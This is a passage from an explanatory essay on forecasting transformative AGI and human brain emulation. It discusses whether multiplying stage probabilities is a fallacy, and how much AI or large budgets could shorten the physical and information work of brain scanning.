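The last five figures are easy to misread. The 70% for wars, for instance, is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, even if smaller wars break out. The estimates also depend on the deadline, and the forecasters give transformative AGI a substantially higher chance beyond 2043.

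Cost, speed of learning, and the production of chips and power are the three steps that lower the combined probability the most. If all three were certain, the other seven would give 14%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate for the cost step on the brain, allowing about a million calculations each time a synapse fires, with a wide range around that figure. One critic calculated that this comes to between 10^20 and 10^21 calculations a second for a whole brain, at least 100 times Schons's estimate for simple model neurons. At the H100 price and speed used earlier for emulation, $25 buys about 8 × 10^14 calculations a second for an hour. Computing would have to become about 120,000 times cheaper for $25 to buy 10^20 calculations a second for an hour.

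Existing AI doesn't seem to need nearly that much computing. The critic pointed out, in a comment on the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, that AI already matched people on many measurable tests of vision. By the paper's reasoning, copying the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. The objection is stronger in December 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For that sort of work, 16% now looks much too low. It is harder to say for "nearly all" work, which includes a lot that isn't done at a computer.

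The forecasters replied that needing 10 to 100 times less computing would raise the step's probability by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even if the step's probability were 36%, the whole chain would give only 0.9%, so someone who thinks transformative AGI is likely by 2043 has to disagree with several of the numbers or with the method.

The forecasters give faster learning only a 40% chance because some skills need practice in the real world. If the right algorithms arrived in 2038, developers would have about five years to train AI for almost every job. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself because it can simulate the board exactly and score the result. Self-driving cars had neither advantage, and despite enormous spending they learned more slowly than teenagers do. Progress since 2023 fits this reasoning fairly well, because some of the largest gains have come in mathematics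 and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Those gains are much weaker evidence of how quickly AI could learn to teach children to swim, one of the forecasters' own examples.

Chip production is growing quickly, and the forecast used earlier puts the world's stock at the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Whether that is enough depends on how much computation one human-level worker needs. That many H100s could run only about 67 workers if each needs 10^20 calculations a second, but nearly 7 million if each needs 10^15. The computation needed per worker also largely determines whether the cost step succeeds, so a forecaster who has assumed success on cost should be more hopeful about chips.

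### Steps that can make up for one another

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected critics to say that they had ignored alternative paths, and replied that their steps were general enough to cover almost any kind of AI. They also expected the complaint that their probabilities were not truly conditional. They replied that they had imagined a world on course for transformative AGI, in which companies build chip factories and power plants much faster than today but the risks of war and regulation are also higher.

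The critic on the forum objected instead that the forecast was "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning it required too many things to go well at once. Suppose progress is the sum of five independent quantities, each equally likely to turn out above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, but their total has a 1 in 2 chance of being above average, because a very good result in one can make up for a poor result in another. Better algorithms can likewise make up for a shortage of chips, and more capable AI can make up for worse robots.

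The forecasters answered that they had used conditional probabilities. The critic replied, correctly, that this doesn't help. In the example, careful conditioning still gives 1 in 32, which is correct but doesn't answer the question being asked. The critic acknowledged that the forecasters' cost step allows for software far more efficient than the brain, but the objection still applies across the other steps. For example, a war that delays chip production by three years need not prevent AGI by 2043 if researchers are five years ahead on algorithms. Adding up delays would handle this case better than multiplying the chances of avoiding them.

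### Yudkowsky's charge of a fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, thinks this style of forecasting is misleading. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver had listed "six stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%.

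By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky finds three faults in arguments of this type:

- **Forecasters don't condition enough.** A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth should be higher. Even people who know this find it hard to change their minds as much about an imagined success as they would about a real one.
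- **They leave out alternative routes.** Some of the stages may be avoidable.
- **They prefer middling probabilities.** A forecaster who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write 95%, so every extra stage pushes the product down. A sceptic can make anything look improbable by listing more stages.

He does not think the second fault mattered much in Silver's case. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more careful statement of the idea, also allows that a low probability may have been reasonable in 2015. The implied 25% was the clearer mistake.

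Silver quickly changed his estimate, to about 5% by September 2015, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*. After Trump had effectively won, Silver admitted to a "big mistake". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports his explanation that the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter post, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Giving Trump a 71% chance at each stage instead of 50% would have produced 12.5%.

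One surprising nomination can't show that the method usually fails, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it shows how much people learned from the first four stages that was not included in the original numbers.

The ten-step AI forecast is open to the third charge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own probabilities and predicted that they would struggle to get above 10%. But assigning 80% to each of the ten steps gives 11%. Readers who find 80% wildly optimistic may be responding to the evidence about AI or to the discomfort of writing down ten high numbers.

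### Replies in defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Kaufman, who had also made the worm forecast, multiplied about thirty probabilities, including the chance that somebody develops a way to extract the information in a frozen brain.

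A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why it is so hard to condition each step properly on the earlier ones in a chain that long. By Kaufman's numbers, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen well and kept frozen. If that did happen, a plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to trace effects like this through all thirty steps.

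Other commenters thought Yudkowsky had insinuated errors without finding any. Kaufman had already made a shorter version after people criticised the first, dropping the steps he considered nearly certain and most of the probability he had assigned to unnamed problems. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he describes the supposed fallacy as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". On that reading, multiplying the probabilities is sound, and the faults are mistakes to correct. Another commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into parts all the time. That is only one person's recollection, and the tournament's questions usually had much nearer deadlines.

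Writing out the steps also makes disagreements easier to find. The people arguing over the ten-step forecast soon got to a specific question, how much computing human-level work needs, and one side said how much its estimate would change if it was wrong about this. If the forecast had only stated that AGI by 2043 was very unlikely, they could not have traced their disagreement to that question.

Refusing to multiply is also risky, because people who judge a long chain as a whole tend to overestimate its probability. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice between two bets. One was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red. The other was to draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back before the next draw. Most people chose the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance.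 They seem to have started from the 90% and not reduced it enough.

*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help explain why people fail to multiply. The marble draws in Bar-Hillel's experiment are independent, but someone who passes the first stages of a job application has probably learned that they could pass the later ones too. A habit of not multiplying would therefore do less harm in job applications than in the experiment.

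The way a forecaster divides an event can also change how probable it seems. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people to estimate the chance that a death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%, because naming the possibilities made them easier to imagine.

Listing the steps in a chain draws attention to the many ways to fail, which may make failure seem more likely. Listing many ways to succeed can have the opposite effect, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. If there were ten independent routes to uploading, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 65%. If the true chance for each were 2%, the total would be 18%, so someone reluctant to assign probabilities that low would greatly overestimate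 it.

So Bar-Hillel's result is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. People may overestimate the probability of an event when they judge it as a whole, and underestimate the probability of each step when they divide it into ten.

### An illustrative chain for emulation

The next table applies the method to a generic human emulation by 2070. The numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. The forecaster judges each step by itself in the middle column, and assumes in the last column that the steps above it have succeeded.

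| Step, by 2070 | Judged by itself | Given the steps above |
|---|---|---|
| Someone funds a project costing tens of billions of dollars | 50% | 50% |
| Researchers scan and trace a whole human brain | 50% | 70% |
| They can infer what its neurons do from their structure | 30% | 50% |
| A fast enough computer is affordable | 80% | 90% |
| They know the remaining rules, such as how synapses change, well enough for the model to work | 40% | 70% |
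| **Product** | **2.4%** | **11%** |

The numbers in the middle and last columns can reflect the same forecaster's view of scanning. If a human scan has a 70% chance with generous funding and a 30% chance without it, and generous funding is 50% likely, the scan's overall chance is 50%. Multiplying the numbers in the middle column is a mistake unless the steps are independent.

Success at the earlier steps is a reason to raise the probabilities of the later ones. A project that has scanned a human brain has probably already emulated the brains of smaller animals, since investors would want to see results before they spent tens of billions. Researchers who can infer what neurons do from their structure will have learned much of what the last step requires. Their success would also suggest that an emulation does not need to track single molecules, so a computer able to run it is more likely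 to be affordable.

The chain covers only emulation from a scanned brain. Suppose a second route, using tiny probes that record inside a living brain, has a 3% chance of succeeding by 2070 if the scanning route fails. The scanning route has an 89% chance of failing in this example, so the second route adds 2.7 percentage points and brings the total to about 14%. It adds little because it also needs money, a fast computer and knowledge of how synapses change.

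The corrected answer is almost six times the first one, but it is still sensitive to the estimates. Lowering each of the five conditional probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the probability of the scanning route from 11% to under 5%, and raising each by ten increases it to 23%. Dividing the steps more finely can also change the answer, even without new evidence about brains. If the forecaster split scanning into preserving, imaging and tracing the brain, each step would need a probability of about 89% for the three together to match the original 70%. A cautious forecaster who wrote 80% for each would lower the probability of the scanning route to 8%.

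A chain for uploading a particular person would need at least one more step, to cover whether the model keeps that person's memories. In the 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories without recordings from that animal. If success at emulation provides no evidence about memory, the probability of both is 14% times 40%, or under 6%. But it probably would provide some, since the last step in the table already requires researchers to understand how synapses change.

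### When a product is trustworthy

A product of probabilities deserves most trust when the steps are few, every step is necessary, and there is evidence for each probability. The GAO's example of two tests that must both finish on time comes close, because managers can look up how often similar tests ran late, while no such record exists for the human brain scans that uploading would require.

A forecaster can check whether the probabilities in a chain are conditional by imagining a piece of news. Suppose a laboratory announces in 2040 that it has emulated a mouse that remembers what it learned before the scan. Most people would become much more confident about the remaining steps to a human emulation. If the forecaster's probabilities for those steps are the same before and after the announcement, they were not conditional. The forecaster can also merge two steps and estimate them together.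 If the answer changes a lot, the estimates should be reconsidered.

An event that requires several steps can't be more likely than the least likely step is on its own, even if nobody can estimate how the steps affect each other. The American programme to map a mouse brain aims only to have the infrastructure ready by 2033. If that means the chance of scanning and tracing a whole human brain by 2035 is less than 1%, then the chance of emulation from such a scan by 2035 is also less than 1%, however likely the other steps are.

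## How much AI or a large budget could shorten the sequence

Most forecasts of uploading extrapolate from the speed at which people do research. If AI takes over much of that research, those trends may be a poor guide. A large budget could also bring the date forward by paying for many laboratories and microscopes at once. How much time either could save depends on how much of the remaining work has to be done in tissue, factories and animals instead of on a computer.

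### Information work and physical work

| Part of the project | Information work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Designing microscopes, aligning images | Preparing tissue, building and running microscopes |
| Tracing | Following neurons, correcting errors | Almost none |
| Learning what neurons do | Choosing experiments, fitting models | Growing neurons, recording living animals |
| Testing | Comparing the model with the original | Training and observing animals |

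AI can do information work as fast as its chips allow, but chemicals still need hours to soak into tissue, and neurons grown in a dish need months to mature.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, David Dalrymple, who led the Nemaload worm project, ranks the parts of the work by how soon AI could speed them up. Tracing is first, since AI began to help with it substantially in 2017. Modelling the brain's activity is second, followed by aiming microscopes so that they need fewer electrons or photons to collect the same data, and then engineering microscopes and machines that prepare tissue. He puts manufacturing, including repairs and replacement parts, last because automating it would take something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots.

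Better-aimed microscopes would reduce the physical work. Software can also replace some experiments. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) proposes a "neural pretty-printer", which would turn an artificial neural network into realistic-looking simulated brain tissue. Researchers could then generate fake scans of the tissue and check whether their software recovers the original network. This would catch many mistakes without using an animal, but it could not reveal features of real neurons that the designers had left out.

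### Amdahl's law

Suppose 20 years of work remain, 15 of information work and 5 of physical work, and none of it can overlap. If AI does the information work ten times as fast, those 15 years shrink to 1.5 and the whole project takes 6.5 years. Even if AI did the information work instantly, the physical work would still take 5 years.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

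1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

With p = 0.75 and s = 10, the project goes 3.1 times as fast. However large s becomes, the factor can't exceed 4.

By the same law, once AI has made the information work ten times as fast, doubling the speed of the physical work would save 2.5 years, while making the information work another ten times faster would save only 1.35 years.

The gain can be even smaller when some of the work runs in parallel. In the earlier 20-year plan for a human emulation, people spend eight years on the critical path learning to predict what neurons do from their structure and two years fitting the model. If AI did both ten times as fast, these tasks would take nine fewer years, but the emulation would run only 4.8 years sooner, in year 15.2. Building the scanners and scanning a brain would still take 15 years, and fitting the model would take another 0.2.

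Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same. AI that chose better experiments might need half as many, which would save time even if each took as long as before. The 5 years in the example therefore limit only what AI can achieve by speeding up information work alone. The three-to-one split is invented, and nobody knows the real one for emulation.

### Why Schons expects smaller gains

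Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of brain emulation enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies. He is right that gains don't multiply across sequential stages. If two stages take equally long, and AI makes one 100 times as fast and the other twice as fast, the whole process is only about 3.9 times as fast, because the slower stage takes up nearly all the time. Gains do multiply within a stage, so half as many animal tests, each taking half as long, would take a quarter of the time.

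His other reasons vary in strength. Chemical reactions limit the speed of much laboratory work, but a laboratory can process thousands of samples at once. The field's skills take years of hands-on training, but that would matter less if robots could do the work. Ethical limits on the use of human brain tissue may be the hardest for AI to change, because they depend on what people will allow.

Schons also warns that new discoveries could lengthen the list of prerequisites. For example, a model might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels. AI could help researchers discover such a requirement sooner. They would then forecast a later date for emulation, even though learning of the requirement early would bring emulation closer.

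The gains in brain mapping are already uneven. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain in proofreading does not speed up the microscopes. AI companies have also seen a large change in one kind of work, programming. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products by January 2026.

Neither figure measures how much faster the research as a whole became. If programming took half of a company's research time, eliminating it would only double the pace. Neuroscience will probably gain less than AI research from the same tools, because AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers.

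Anders Sandberg, who took part in the discussion with Dalrymple, describes a harder problem. When a brain model does not match the real animal, the fault could lie in the simulation, the scan or the recordings, and AI assistants could check all three at once. But if none of them is at fault, the model may be missing some feature of the biology. Identifying it takes a deep understanding of the field and perhaps a new kind of measurement.

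The discussion's host replied that AI could still help a lot if it let researchers reach this hard question more often, perhaps several times a day instead of a few times a week. That seems right, but Sandberg also worried about wrong models that fit the data well, and faster fitting could produce more of them.

### A schedule for emulation after AGI

Suppose AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly became superintelligent, leaving only the physical delays. One rough estimate from 2026 gives this schedule for emulating a human brain:

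| Stage | Time | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and test it | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

The first stage would need at least two batches of neurons, one to work out the rules and another to check them. It would take longer if computer simulations of molecules could not replace most of the experiments. The stages have to run mostly in sequence, because there is little point in testing a mouse model before knowing the rules, or in destroying a human brain before the mouse model works.

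The estimated total is about six months if nearly everything goes well and, more realistically, more than a year, but the ranges in the table add up to between 7 and 20 months. One person worked out these rough figures with help from an AI model, and they seem to have had little public scrutiny. A commenter who agreed with the author's wider case against investing in emulation complained that almost nobody was reading it.

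Forecasters on Metaculus were far more doubtful, giving a 1% chance of mind uploading within five years of AGI. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, because the schedule assumes that someone spends around $10 billion and that AI removes every delay in planning and analysis, while the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would try and whether the first AGI would be that capable.

The schedule's weakest assumption seems to be that enough microscopes can be built in time. Even with faster expansion microscopes, which nobody has built yet, imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in four months would require 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two would require 96,000. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Under the schedule, the microscopes would be built during the earlier stages, but Dalrymple expects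 AI to automate manufacturing last. Unless someone expands the factories before AGI arrives, building the microscopes could easily add years.

The schedule also allows for few failures. If the human scan turns out to have missed an important protein, nobody can go back and measure it. A cautious team would want to emulate several mice, and perhaps monkeys, first.

Tests of long-term learning would also be slow. To check whether an emulated mouse changes over six months as real mice do, researchers need six months of observations of real mice. They could make these observations before AGI arrives, but only if they already know what to measure. The schedule is therefore more useful as an estimate of how soon emulation could follow AGI than as a prediction of when it will.

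### Whether AI could find a better way to scan

The schedule assumes that even a superintelligence would probably not find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain. The details that matter are about 15 nanometres across and spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. Many come from a person's experiences, so nobody could work them out from the person's genes or other people's brains.

It is doubtful that anyone could scan a living brain in enough detail, because light scatters before it gets deep into the tissue and magnetic resonance signals become too weak when the voxels are very small. No one yet knows how to get petabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it, either.

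The argument is weaker for preserved brains. The same estimate puts the wiring and synapse properties at about 2 petabytes, while images of the whole brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take at least a zettabyte, or 500,000 times as much. A method that measured only what an emulation needs could therefore be much faster. Some researchers already label neurons with DNA barcodes to read connections with sequencing machines instead of microscopes. This has not yet produced a dense map of a whole brain's synapses. It also loses much of the spatial and molecular detail and, like protein barcoding, has to start in a living brain.

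Experts disagree widely even about how long existing methods would take. At the Foresight Institute workshop, Logan Collins of Washington University suggested that a single X-ray beamline at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could image a whole human brain in about a year. Dalrymple estimated about 3,000 beamline-years, even assuming the technology became ten times faster. His figure is higher partly because he wanted enough detail to measure the size of each synapse. When estimates for a known technology differ this much, nobody can be very confident about what a superintelligence would fail to invent.

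### Amodei's prediction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10. He called uploading "almost certainly possible in principle" but thought that technological and societal challenges would probably delay it beyond those 5 to 10 years.

A tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption, because any work that AI can't speed up must account for less than a tenth of the time neuroscience takes now. Even with that speed-up, Amodei expects uploading to arrive after his window closes. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey expected human emulation in 2125, about a century after the survey. If AI compressed all of that century's work into ten years, emulation would arrive just as Amodei's window closed. His prediction therefore suggests either that uploading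 needs more than a century of ordinary research or that AI would speed it up less than the rest of neuroscience.

Amodei's later comments don't give a date for uploading. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" but carry risks he finds "disquieting". He also suspects that powerful AI will arrive in much less than five years. If so, the ten-year window would end before 2041. Uploading in the mid-2040s or a century later would fit his prediction.

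Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome was much more optimistic. At the 2023 workshop, he discussed uploading a human brain within five years, after a one-year scan costing less than $100 million. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a thousand times as much at today's equipment prices. Less than two years of McIntyre's five remain, and nobody has mapped even a mouse's brain.

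### Dalrymple's crash programme

Money can speed up physical work without AI, mainly by paying for more of it to happen at once. In 2023 Dalrymple presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The discussion of the plan puts its cost at about $500 billion over 15 years. Laboratories would expand brain tissue, label its proteins and image it with a vast number of light-sheet microscopes. AI would use experiments on living human tissue to learn how to turn the images into a working model.

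Dalrymple worked out the cost of the microscopes as follows:

1. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding them 11-fold in each direction increases this to about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. A light-sheet microscope images about 10,000 cubic microns a second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10^14 seconds of microscope time.
3. Finishing in ten years requires about 600,000 microscopes.
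4. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

The result depends heavily on the speed of the microscopes. His figures imply about six million microscope-years, whereas the LICONN method would need about 890,000 at its demonstrated speed. At the same price per microscope, LICONN would reduce the bill to about $18 billion, and the faster version, which nobody has built, would reduce it to $320 million. Research into faster imaging could therefore save far more than it cost, but a project that waited for the results would start later.

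X-rays might also shorten the sequence. Dalrymple estimated that 300 beamlines could do the imaging in ten years for about $3 billion. But X-rays can distinguish very few protein labels, so this works only if researchers can infer a neuron's receptors from its shape. To test that, they would first have to label the proteins in samples from every part of the brain, so the plan would still depend on protein labeling, its riskiest step.

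### Sandberg's responses

Sandberg noted that 600,000 microscopes would fill a floor about 780 metres on each side, but he did not dismiss the plan. He suggested starting with six microscopes and small test systems, then moving up to 60, 600 and so on once each stage worked.

He also expected prices to fall. Going from one microscope to over 500,000 takes 19 doublings of total production, and if each doubling cuts the cost per microscope by 20%, the last one costs 1.4% as much as the first. This is probably too optimistic, because the $200,000 price already reflects experience with similar instruments. If manufacturers had made 5,000 of them before the project began, making another 600,000 would be only about seven doublings, and the price would fall to about 21% of today's.

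He worried most that the project would fail to connect its experiments, scans and models in a working loop. This is harder to fix with money than a shortage of microscopes. If researchers rush, they may scan a brain before they know what to measure and then have to start again, but going slowly means paying staff for longer.

Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the recordings. They could run many of these tests at once. But an organoid has no behaviour or memories to check, so a model that passed might still fail as an emulation of an animal.

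A large budget can also pay for alternatives. Dalrymple said that with $1 billion he would begin by funding two ways of labelling proteins, along with an X-ray beamline, organoids, robotic assembly lines for microscopes and a completed worm upload. Only one of the labelling methods has to work, so trying both at once could save years compared with trying one after the other.

### How quickly the field could use the money

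Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even when it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Funding is probably only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. The three winning projects at the 2023 workshop received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

A sudden $1 billion would be hard to spend well. If a funder spread it over five years and used half for staff at $200,000 a year each, that would pay for 500 people, enough to double the field. Many of them would need training from the same few experts trying to run the project, and new laboratories take years to build.

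Zanichelli and colleagues recommend start-ups and focused research organisations, which bring scientists and engineers together to build a particular tool or dataset. They also want reliable long-term funding. These would suit the work better than many separate academic grants, but people would still need training.

If powerful AI arrives within five years, much of the software people write before then may soon be obsolete. Microscope factories, preserved tissue and long recordings of animals would still be useful, because AI could not produce them instantly. Someone who expects AGI soon and wants uploading to follow quickly should therefore spend more on the physical work.

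### How uploading could come to depend on AI

Uploading already requires some AI, because nobody could afford to proofread a human connectome by hand. AGI may not be necessary, since people might eventually finish the remaining research without it. But if AGI comes first and does most of that research, the fastest route to uploading will depend on it.

AI could also weaken the case for funding emulation. Jacob Cannell, a researcher at the 2023 workshop, argued that emulations would make economic sense as workers only if they cost no more than AGI. If AI does the same work much more cheaply, the money will have to come from people who want to survive as uploads or to study the brain. A forecast that relies on AI to do the research shouldn't also assume that investors will pay for emulations to do office work.

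The 20-year example shows how much the date of emulation could depend on when AI arrives. Suppose people start in 2026, three quarters of the remaining work is always information work, and AI makes that part ten times as fast from the year it arrives. Without AI, they finish in 2046. If AI arrives in 2031, they finish around 2036, and if it arrives in 2041, they finish around 2043. Each year's delay in AI delays the emulation by about eight months. Two forecasters who agree on everything about brains and microscopes could therefore give dates about seven years apart if one expects AI in 2031 and the other in 2041.
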